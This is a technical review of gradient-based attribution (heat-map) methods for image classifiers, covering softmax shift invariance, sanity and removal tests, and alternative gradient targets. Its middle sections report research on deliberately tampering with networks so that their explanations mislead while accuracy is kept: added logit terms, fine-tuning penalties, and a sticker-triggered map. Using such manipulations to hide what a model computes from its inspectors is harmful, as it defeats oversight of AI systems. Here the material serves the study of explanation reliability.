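# Reliability of logit-gradient attribution methods for model interpretability

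## Logits, input gradients and what makes an explanation faithful

Logit-gradient attribution methods are used to explain single predictions of a neural network, usually an image classifier. They differentiate one of the network's raw output scores (logits) with respect to the input and treat the result as a measure of how much each part of the input mattered. The basic version takes one backward pass, and several of the best-known heat-map tools build on it. It is hard to establish whether such a map reflects what the network computes, partly because nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

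### Classifiers and their gradients

For an input x and a choice among C classes, a classifier returns C numbers f₁(x), …, f_C(x), called logits. A logit can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The model predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which equals −log pᵢ when the correct class is i. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct class nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

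An input gradient is a list of partial derivatives, one for each number in the input. Each derivative measures how fast some output changes when that number moves slightly and the rest stay fixed. This output, the target of the gradient, can be a logit or a loss, among other choices. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, distinguish the logit gradient ∇fᵢ(x) from the loss gradient, which is the gradient of −log pᵢ and so depends on all the logits.

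A small classifier shows that the choice matters. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes with logits 2x₁, x₂ and 0. At the point (1, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the model predicts the first class. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of the first class to 0.468. At x₂ = 3 that probability is 0.259, and the model predicts the second class. Yet the gradient of the first logit is (2, 0), which would usually be read to mean that x₂ is irrelevant. The gradient misses the effect because x₂ changes the first class's probability only through the second logit.

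For an image, the same calculation gives one derivative for each pixel and colour channel. To draw a heat map, practitioners typically take absolute values and plot the largest of the three channels at each pixel. Reading the map relies on an assumption that Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) state in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, that inputs with larger gradient magnitudes are more relevant to the prediction.

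### From probabilities to logits

In early work, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of a class probability rather than a logit. They distrusted raw scores partly because a support vector machine's score has no direct meaning as a probability. With a common choice of kernel, the score also fades to zero away from the training data, so its derivative can point in the wrong direction for a point on the far side of a cluster. Their remedy was to fit a second, probabilistic classifier that imitates the first and to differentiate the imitation. They also cautioned that the gradient explains the model's behavior, and that the model may be wrong about the world.

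Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers and differentiated the unnormalised class score, or logit. The reason they gave for using the logit came from a different task, generating an artificial image that a network scores highly for a class. They argued that an optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, whereas raising the logit keeps the optimisation on the class of interest. They also tried optimising the probability and found the resulting images "not visually prominent". They then used the logit for heat maps of real photographs, which they justified with an argument from linear models. If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is approximately such a sum close to a given image,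 and the gradient supplies the weights.

The argument about competing classes is reasonable for drawing a typical goose or dumbbell. It applies less well to explaining a prediction, because a prediction is a comparison between classes. In the three-class example, x₂ affects the first class only through a competitor's score, which is the influence Simonyan and colleagues wanted to exclude.

Several later methods process the gradient further, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give compact definitions of them:

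- Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input it belongs to.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for several copies of the input with random noise added.
- Grad-CAM differentiates the logit with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map.

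If the target does not depend on an input, none of this processing attributes anything to that input. In the example, the first logit has the same gradient everywhere, so gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) all return (2, 0).

An older objection applies to derivatives of any kind. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that a partial derivative identifies which changes would make an image more or less like a car, rather than what in the image indicates a car. These can differ even when the derivative is computed perfectly, so a heat map may suit one reader's purpose but not another's.

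### Faithful, plausible and stable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. For an image classifier, an attribution map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the output depends on. Explanations that are plausible but not faithful are dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

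They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations help people perform a task does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting the model's errors, although the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. Judging image explanations by eye can also mislead. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model, and found some of them strikingly similar.

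Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on a few assumptions, usually unstated. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. This is debatable, because two networks might well reach identical outputs through different computations. The assumption matters a good deal for logit gradients, because adding the same function to every logit changes the gradients but not the probabilities. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it unproductive to label explanations strictly faithful or unfaithful, since any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere, and they asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, still find no consensus on what a correct attribution is. A thesis of November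 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem in which different proxies can support different conclusions.

Stability is a separate property. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it by searching a small neighbourhood of the input for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. In one of their examples, a network assigned a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308. They searched for a nearly indistinguishable version that would change the explanation, and found one with a probability of 0.7307 and a very different gradient map.

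Such a case seems to count heavily against a method if similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were less sure that they should. A model may depend on background noise in a way that varies from image to image, and someone debugging that model would want the map to show it. A method can also easily be stable without being faithful, for example by returning the same map for every input. SmoothGrad is a more realistic example. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's maps cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, and that this bound tightens as the added noise grows. The proof does not establish that the smoothed map picks out the right pixels, which has to be tested by experiment.

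### Testing a heat map

The most direct experiment is the removal test, which Samek and colleagues introduced for heat maps of images. The tester ranks the pixels by their values in the map, replaces the highest-ranked ones with an uninformative value such as a constant, and records how far the model's output falls. If the map is good, the output should fall steeply. The tester can instead replace the lowest-ranked pixels, which should change the output little. One advantage is that the test uses the same model that the map is supposed to explain.

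The result of a test can depend on which output the tester records, because a test that scores the output being explained can miss the same effects as the explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the probability or the accuracy, and advise against the logit. In the three-class example, setting x₂ to 0 leaves the first logit at 2, so a test scored by logits would support the claim that x₂ is irrelevant, even though the probability of the first class rises from 0.665 to about 0.787.

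A second difficulty is that deleting pixels produces images unlike those the model was trained on. The output may fall because the deleted pixels were important or because the image looks strange. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) deleted 90% of the pixels at random from images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

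Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) builds on that comparison. The tester deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch on the altered data and measures their accuracy. Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with sixteen inputs, four of them informative, using a ranking deliberately reversed to put the uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the deleted inputs held no information, but with retraining it stayed level until informative inputs were deleted.

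On three sets of photographs, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad, despite its stability, was often worse than a single gradient map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

A drawback of retraining is that the tester measures a different network from the one that produced the heat map. The test therefore shows whether the deleted pixels carried information about the label that a similar network could learn. Hooker and colleagues argue that such pixels were very likely informative to the original model too, which is plausible but still an inference. They also acknowledge that accuracy may stay high after important pixels are deleted if other pixels repeat the same information. Shah and colleagues note that on real photographs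 nobody knows which features the model has learned, so there is nothing to check the test itself against.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) criticise the test further in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They found that blurring heat maps beforehand improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add any information about the model. The shape of the deleted area seems to explain this. On a set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71.0% after deleting half of each image as scattered random pixels, but 28.2% after deleting one random rectangle of the same area. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so deleting scattered pixels removes less information. This casts some doubt on the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both tend to remove whole objects. A good score is still useful, but it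 does not prove that a heat map is faithful to the model.

The weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the heat maps before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed, although its maps look clean. Results were mixed for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, where the outline of the object stayed visible but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately.

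The randomisation test is best used to rule methods out, and even then with care. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because noise differs from one run to the next. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their success on the test. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map ought to keep some of its structure. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation but clearly beat the plain gradient in a removal test. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), both methods passed on tasks designed so that the researchers knew which object determined the label.

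The gradient of the first logit in the three-class example would also pass, because random weights would change it from (2, 0), even though the original map misses x₂. How often trained networks behave like this example is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how they were trained. Anyone who uses these maps therefore still has to ask whether logit gradients are faithful to a classifier's predictions, when they are unavoidable, and whether specially trained models give better ones.

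## Why the same predictions can come with different logit gradients

In the three-class example, the gradient of the first logit is (2, 0) even though x₂ affects the prediction. Another classifier can make exactly the same predictions with almost any other gradient for that logit. Softmax is shift-invariant, meaning that adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. That number can be any function of the input, and the function's gradient is then added to the gradient of every logit.

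### The shift

Srinivas and Fleuret take a classifier with logits f₁(x), …, f_C(x) and any function g(x) that returns a single number. They build a second classifier by adding g(x) to every logit. Its probabilities are

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(fᵢ) / [exp(g) Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)] = pᵢ

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the two classifiers give the same probabilities at every input, and therefore the same losses. But the first classifier's logit gradients are ∇fᵢ, while the second's are ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

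The loss gradient stays the same. For class i it equals

−∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

The shift adds −∇g to the first term and Σⱼ pⱼ ∇g to the second. The probabilities sum to one, so the second contribution is ∇g and the two cancel.

In the three-class example, adding g = 5x₂ to every logit changes the logits from 2x₁, x₂ and 0 to 2x₁ + 5x₂, 6x₂ and 5x₂. At (1, 1) they are now 7, 6 and 5, and the probabilities are the same as before, but the gradient of the first logit has changed from (2, 0) to (2, 5). Raising x₂ still lowers the first class's probability, yet the new map makes x₂ look like the most important input and one that favours that class. The loss gradient for the first class at (1, 1) is about (−0.670, 0.245) in both classifiers.

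Setting g = −2x₁ instead makes the first logit zero everywhere, so its heat map is blank. More generally, setting g = h − f₁ turns the first logit into any chosen function h. But the same ∇g is added to every class's gradient, so choosing the map for one class determines the maps for the others, and the difference between two logits never changes.

Processing the gradient does not remove the effect of the shift. With g = 5x₂, gradient times input at (1, 1), SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) all return (2, 5). A removal test scored by logits is also misleading, because setting x₂ to 0 now lowers the first logit from 7 to 2, although the probabilities respond as they did before the shift.

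An ordinary network can make such a shift without extra parts. Its last layer usually computes the logit of class k as wₖ·h(x), where h(x) is the list of features from the last hidden layer and wₖ is a vector of weights. Adding the same vector c to every wₖ adds g(x) = c·h(x) to every logit. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a numerical check on a random ten-class layer with 1,000 random feature vectors. Each of 100 trials combined such a shift with a reversible change of the features and adjusted the weights to compensate for that change. No probability changed by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

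If the logits are the real outputs and the probabilities only a convenient way of presenting them, the two classifiers are different models and could fairly have different explanations. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, reply that this view would call for a training loss with target values for the logits. The usual loss compares only the probabilities with the labels. Common software offers a version of it that accepts logits, but it applies softmax internally. This reply seems right for a classifier whose users see its probabilities or its chosen class, but weaker if another system uses the raw logits.

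### A demonstration on VGG19

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied the shift to VGG19, a convolutional image classifier that others had already trained on ImageNet. The last pooling layer of this network produces a small grid of activations (unit outputs) for each of its many channels. Lerma and Lucas took the activation in the top-left corner of every grid, added them up and multiplied the sum by a constant K:

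t = K Σₖ A₀₀ₖ

With K set to 10, adding t to all the logits leaves the network's probabilities unchanged for every image.

They then drew Grad-CAM maps at the last convolutional layer of both networks, once from the logit and once from the probability. For a photograph containing a soccer ball, the altered network's logit map highlighted the upper left corner instead of the ball. For the class "maze", the altered network's logit map again highlighted the corner, while the other three maps highlighted lines drawn on the grass. A photograph of a dog gave a similar result. In every case, the probability maps were the same for both networks.

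The maps moved to the corner itself, which is a little surprising. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (Viering, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard Grad-CAM calculation, which averages each channel's gradient over all positions and weights the channels by these averages. The added term should then raise every channel's weight about equally, and the map should highlight places with high total activation, wherever they are. The published maps may come from a variant that keeps the gradients at different positions separate. Under either calculation, a large enough K makes the added term far outweigh the part of the gradient that concerns the prediction.

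Further training cannot remove the term. If E is the training loss and yᵢ are the probabilities, the chain rule gives

∂E/∂t = Σᵢ (∂E/∂yᵢ)(∂yᵢ/∂t) = 0

because no probability depends on t. The added connection therefore carries no error signal back into the network, and the original parameters receive the same updates as they would without it. Lerma and Lucas note that training both networks from scratch with the same starting weights would give the same final parameters. This argument covers only the loss. In their network K is a fixed constant. If K were a trainable weight, a penalty on the size of the weights would gradually shrink it.

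Lerma and Lucas distinguish this failure from the "Clever Hans" effect, in which a classifier relies on something incidental, such as a watermark that appears on photographs of horses. In that case, a heat map that highlights the watermark is correct and exposes a fault in the model. The altered VGG19 classifies as well as before, but its heat map is wrong. They also point out that anyone with access to a model repository could replace a network with an altered version, and nobody would notice from its outputs.

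### Changing explanations by editing or fine-tuning a model

The altered VGG19 has an extra connection that an inspector could find. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed explanations without altering a network's architecture. They fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers on the usual classification loss plus a penalty computed from the heat maps. One penalty pushed the maps towards a fixed region, such as the image border, regardless of the image. Another suppressed the pixels that originally ranked highest, and a third moved the centre of the map.

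The method generalised to images outside the training set. By Heo and colleagues' own threshold, the border penalty successfully moved Grad-CAM maps for 89.2% of 10,000 validation images with VGG19, 97.3% with ResNet50 and 81.8% with DenseNet121. Accuracy fell by 0.9, 1.9 and 0.7 percentage points respectively. They also tried to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "firetruck" on composite images containing both. With Grad-CAM, the swap worked on most images for ResNet50 but hardly ever for DenseNet121.

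Fine-tuning might have changed which pixels the network used, so the new maps could be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this with a removal test on a DenseNet121 they had fine-tuned to lower the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Deleting pixels in the original map's order affected the original and fine-tuned networks almost identically, while using the new map's order had less effect than deleting pixels at random. Removal tests have weaknesses, but a map that does worse than chance on its own network is probably wrong. The border penalty also worked on a ResNet50 that was undergoing adversarial training, so adversarial training does not by itself protect a model's explanations from tampering.

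Srinivas and Fleuret give the shift as the analytical reason for results like these, but it is probably only part of the reason. A pure shift would not reduce accuracy, and these networks lost some. Heo and colleagues instead suggest that many decision boundaries fit the same data about equally well but have very different gradients. Heo and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations. Drawing the fine-tuned networks' maps from probabilities would help, because a pure shift would not change those maps.

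*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) later used similar fine-tuning to manipulate two other kinds of explanation. These are feature visualisations, which are synthetic images meant to show what a unit responds to, and visual circuits, which are groups of connected units meant to account for some behaviour. One term in the training loss keeps the network's outputs close to those of the original, which is stricter than preserving its accuracy.

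Viering and colleagues found a manipulation that leaves even the logits unchanged. They added a channel to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 that outputs 100 at every position for every image, connected it to the next layer with large weights, and adjusted the biases to cancel its effect. Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.594%, against 71.592% for the original, a difference they attribute to rounding. The Grad-CAM maps became flat because the logit is extremely sensitive to the new channel, which never varies. Gradients with respect to the pixels do not change, since no pixel affects that channel. Gradients with respect to internal activations can therefore differ between networks that compute the same logits. Using gradients of the probabilities instead would not generally prevent this, because the new channel affects different logits by different amounts.

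### What ordinary training does to the shared part

All of these networks were deliberately built to change an explanation. The derivation proves that classifiers with misleading logit gradients exist, but not whether ordinary training produces them. Lerma and Lucas suggest that two training runs could end with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients, but they give no example.

The average of all the logits at a given input is a useful measure of the shared part. In a network with a linear last layer, this average equals w̄·h(x) plus a constant, where w̄ is the average of the class weight vectors. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight vector wₖ is (pₖ − yₖ)h(x), where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so a step of plain gradient descent changes the individual weight vectors but not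 their average.

What remains of w̄, the mean of the class weight vectors, comes from the random initialisation. If the initial weights are independent with a mean of zero, w̄ is about 1/√C times as long as the weight vector of a single class, where C is the number of classes. Before training adds differences between the classes, this is 32% for ten classes and 3% for a thousand. The shared part of the logits can still change during training, because the features h(x) change.

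Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes even this remnant. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived that the sum of the class weights shrinks by a factor exp(−λt), where λ is the decay strength and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The rate does not depend on the data. When they trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the measured sums matched the formula almost exactly. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the decay is slightly faster than this formula predicts, because the formula treats training as continuous and real training takes finite steps.

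The sum can decay slowly. Kunin and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (about 39,000 steps) with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images. By their formula, a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ would leave about two thirds of the initial sum at the end of training, while 5 × 10⁻³ would leave almost none.

Once w̄ reaches zero, the average logit is the same at every input, and the probabilities determine every logit gradient. In the three-class example, the first logit would become (4x₁ − x₂)/3, and its gradient, (4/3, −1/3), would include the effect of x₂ with the correct sign. For image classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the freedom that Srinivas and Fleuret describe may therefore be largely theoretical, at least in the last layer. This would also be a partial, rather mundane answer to their question of why the gradients of standard networks look structured when they could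 be arbitrary. They look for the answer in the probability density over inputs that the logits imply.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so the steps for different classes no longer cancel. In a language model the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and Adam enlarges the steps for rare tokens relative to those for common ones. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports that, in models of 125 million to 760 million parameters, the mean of all the token vectors was 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as a typical token vector. Random initialisation with about 50,000 tokens would give a ratio of about 0.004. When all tokens shared a single scale, the ratio was only 0.01 to 0.03, which is good evidence that Adam's separate scales cause the drift.

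Weight decay does not reliably prevent the average logit from growing. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, trained small language models at seven learning rates. At the higher rates, the average logit grew very large, and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ made only a slight difference. Subtracting the average token vector after every step held the average logit at zero and, as the theory requires, left the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

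Rounding errors can also make the shared part grow. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, studied networks after long training without regularisation, when the correct logit can exceed all the others by more than about 16. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed gradient for the correct class is then exactly zero, while the other classes still have tiny gradients. The gradients no longer add up to zero, and w̄ starts to drift in the direction opposite to the average feature vector. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that w̄ and the average feature vector reinforce each other and grow exponentially. In one of their experiments, even the logits of the correct classes became very negative. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the sudden jumps in training loss that they attribute to this process.

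These studies measured weights and average logits, not heat maps. The shared part could be large but still have a small gradient if it is nearly constant across inputs. A direct test would compare logit maps before and after subtracting the average logit. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) comes fairly close by comparing attributions computed from logits with those computed from probabilities. The differences narrowed as the number of classes increased. But the two targets also weight the competing classes differently, so the comparison does not isolate the shared part.

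### Models with a single output

Some models do not have this freedom, because any change to their raw outputs changes their predictions. A yes-or-no classifier often has one logit f and computes its probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Each probability corresponds to exactly one logit, f = log(p/(1 − p)), so two such models that agree on every probability also agree on every logit and every gradient with respect to the input. The same holds for a classifier that applies a separate sigmoid to each label's logit, and for a regression model, whose raw output is the prediction itself.

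A binary classifier can use one logit with a sigmoid or two logits, f₁ and f₂, with a softmax. The two designs make the same predictions when the single logit equals f₁ − f₂, because the softmax's first probability is the sigmoid of that difference. In the softmax design, adding the same function of the input to both logits can change their gradients without changing the predictions. The single-logit design does not have this problem because its predictions determine its logit.

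### Ripples in the loss

The loss gradient is immune to the shift, but someone can still manipulate it by changing the predictions very slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but the wave's slope can reach mε, so the absolute changes in the gradient can add up to mεD across D inputs. Even with ε fixed, this total can grow without limit as m increases.

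Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x₂) to only the first logit in the three-class example changes that logit by at most 0.001 and the probability of the first class by less than 0.0003. But the logit's derivative with respect to x₂, which was zero, now varies between −10 and 10. The corresponding entry in the loss gradient was 0.245 at (1, 1). Near that point it now ranges from about −3.1 to 3.6, and changing x₂ by about 0.0003 can move it from one extreme to the other.

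Viering and colleagues added a ripple to every logit of VGG-16, using a sawtooth function with a height of at most 0.01 and a slope of 100. A small random network determined what the Grad-CAM maps would show. Accuracy stayed at 71.592%. In another version, the maps looked normal unless the image contained a small smiley sticker, in which case they highlighted the sticker. Both versions add the same amount to every logit, so they are also shifts and would not affect maps computed from probabilities. A ripple in a single logit, as in the three-class example, would affect those maps too.

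Averaging gradients over nearby inputs cancels ripples but not smooth shifts such as 5x₂. SmoothGrad removes a ripple if its noise is much wider than one wave. In the three-class example, the ripple would change the first logit's Integrated Gradients attribution to x₂ by at most 0.001, with (0, 0) as the baseline. The experiments of Heo and colleagues point the same way, although they did not use ripples as such. Fooling SmoothGrad convincingly on VGG19 lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five most probable) by about 10%, compared with about 1% for their other manipulations. Taking the gradient of the loss or the probability does not remove a ripple in one logit.

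## What can be differentiated instead of a single logit

The shift adds the same gradient to every logit, so it cancels in any target that depends only on differences between logits. Four such targets are the probability of a class, its logarithm, the difference between two logits, and one logit minus the mean of all of them. The gradient of each is a weighted sum of terms ∇fᵢ − ∇fₖ, where i is the explained class and k is a rival class. The targets differ in how much weight they give each rival.

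The table lists the gradients and their values for the first class of the three-class example at two points. The logit difference is the first class's logit minus the second's.

| Target | Gradient | At (1, 1) | At (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | ∇fᵢ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability | pᵢ Σₖ pₖ (∇fᵢ − ∇fₖ) | (0.445, −0.163) | (0.0003, −0.0001) |
| Log-probability | Σₖ pₖ (∇fᵢ − ∇fₖ) | (0.670, −0.245) | (0.0003, −0.0001) |
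| Difference between two logits | ∇fᵢ − ∇fₖ | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Logit minus the mean logit | (1/C) Σₖ (∇fᵢ − ∇fₖ) | (1.33, −0.33) | (1.33, −0.33) |

Adding g to every logit changes the building block ∇fᵢ − ∇fₖ to (∇fᵢ + ∇g) − (∇fₖ + ∇g), where ∇g cancels. The weights depend only on the probabilities or the number of classes, which the shift does not change.

### Probability and log-probability

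The probability of class i rises with its own logit at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and falls with a rival's logit at the rate pᵢpₖ. Combining these rates with the gradients of the logits gives

∇pᵢ = pᵢ (∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ)

which is the formula in the table written another way. At (1, 1), the three logits have gradients (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and their average weighted by probability is about (1.330, 0.245). Subtracting this from (2, 0) leaves (0.670, −0.245), the gradient of the log-probability. Multiplying by p₁ = 0.665 gives (0.445, −0.163), the gradient of the probability. Both have a negative entry for x₂, the effect that the logit gradient missed.

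In *ECSEL*, which presents a classifier with explicit equations for its logits, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) point out that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the logits. A feature can therefore raise a class's logit and still make the class less likely. Suppose the example had another input, currently zero, that added its own value to the first logit and three times its value to the second. At (1, 1), the weighted average of its effects would be about 1.40, which is more than its effect of 1 on the first logit. Increasing this input would therefore lower the first class's probability, although a logit map would show it as evidence for the class.

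The probability gradient shows how quickly the reported probability would change with the input. The log-probability gradient measures the same change in relative terms. For example, at (1, 1), raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the first class's probability by about 0.67% of its current value. The log-probability gradient is also the negative of the loss gradient, so it suits questions about how well the model's prediction fits a given label.

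Since ∇log pᵢ = ∇pᵢ/pᵢ, the gradients of pᵢ and log pᵢ differ only in scale for any single image, and a heat map scaled to its own maximum should look the same with either. When Lerma and Lucas compared them using Grad-CAM on VGG19, the differences were barely visible, though the formula implies there should be none apart from rounding. They did see a difference with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that adds up gradients over a series of images between a baseline and the real image. The factor 1/pᵢ varies along that series, so the log-probability gives relatively more weight to images in which the class is still unlikely.

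### The difference between two logits

A logit difference is the log of a probability ratio, fᵢ − fₖ = log(pᵢ/pₖ). Its gradient gives a contrastive explanation of why the model favours one class over a named alternative. The gradient also describes the decision boundary between the two classes, where their logits are equal. Moving the input along the gradient changes the logit difference fastest.

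The gradient depends on which class the first class is compared with. Against the second class, it is (2, −1). Against the third, it is (2, 0), which correctly shows that x₂ has no effect on the ratio between the first and third classes' probabilities. Readers of such a map need to know which comparison class it uses.

With a thousand classes, the runner-up is an obvious class to compare against, but two nearly identical images may have different runners-up and therefore quite different maps. A single comparison also leaves out every other class. A feature may raise the predicted class's logit relative to the runner-up's and still lower the predicted class's probability by raising a third class's logit more.

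### A logit minus the mean of all logits

Subtracting the mean logit from a class's logit avoids the need to choose a second class for comparison. The resulting target measures how far the class's logit is above or below the average. It equals log pᵢ minus the mean of all the log-probabilities, so it is the same for any two models with the same predicted probabilities.

The disadvantage of subtracting the mean is that every rival class counts equally, however unlikely it is. Suppose the example had another 997 classes, each with a constant logit of −20. Their combined probability at (1, 1) would be only about 0.00002%, and the probability gradient would barely change. But with the mean taken over 1,000 logits, the gradient of the first logit minus the mean would be (1.998, −0.001), so the effect of x₂ would almost disappear again, this time without any shift.

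Once weight decay has made the average logit constant, the raw logit has the same gradient as the logit minus that average. An ordinary logit map for a network with a thousand classes may therefore give almost no weight to the one competing class that matters.

### Saturation

At (5, 1), the logits are 10, 1 and 0, and the first class has a probability of about 0.9998. The log-probability gradient is roughly two thousand times smaller than at (1, 1), while the logit difference has the same gradient as before. Saturation of this kind is the usual reason for avoiding probabilities. Its source becomes clear if the log-probability gradient is rewritten as

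∇log pᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) Σₖ qₖ (∇fᵢ − ∇fₖ)

where the sum runs over the rivals and qₖ = pₖ/(1 − pᵢ) is each rival's share of the remaining probability. As the model becomes certain, 1 − pᵢ approaches zero and takes the whole gradient with it. The probability gradient has a further factor of pᵢ, so it also vanishes for very unlikely classes.

The tiny gradient is accurate for small changes. Lowering x₁ from 5 to 4 reduces the first class's probability only to 0.9988. But setting x₁ to 0 reduces it to 0.212, and the model switches to the second class. When the predicted probability is close to 1, the gradient can therefore be a very poor estimate of the effect of removing an important input.

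Saturation affects a single heat map less than one might expect from these numbers, because the factor 1 − pᵢ multiplies every pixel's derivative equally. In the example, the first entry of the log-probability gradient is about −2.74 times the second at both points, so a map scaled to its own maximum would look the same. The pattern changes only if the logit gradients or the rival classes' shares of the remaining probability change. The factor also leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged, and many removal tests use only that ranking.

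The size of the gradient matters when a method combines gradients from several inputs. Lerma and Lucas argue that path methods such as Integrated Gradients largely avoid saturation because they include images for which the model is still undecided. This holds in the example, where Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) to (5, 1) attributes about 0.705 of the first class's probability to x₁ and −0.038 to x₂, although the gradient at the end point is nearly zero. SmoothGrad does not avoid saturation if the model is confident about all the noisy copies. If the model is confident about only some of them, the gradients from the others dominate the average.

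Rounding can also distort the pattern by making the explained class's own term exactly zero while the tiny terms for the other classes stay nonzero, an asymmetry that Liu and colleagues found during long training runs.

The log-odds, log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), avoid both difficulties. Their gradient is the log-probability gradient divided by 1 − pᵢ, which cancels the saturating factor. In the example, the gradient is about (2, −0.731) at both points. Software can compute the log-odds directly from the logits as fᵢ − log Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(fₖ), and the shift cancels here too.

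### Regions that several classes share

These formulas carry over to Grad-CAM. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that the map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps. If Eₖ is the logit map for class k and Mᵢ is the probability map for class i, both before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, then

Mᵢ = pᵢ Σₖ pₖ (Eᵢ − Eₖ)

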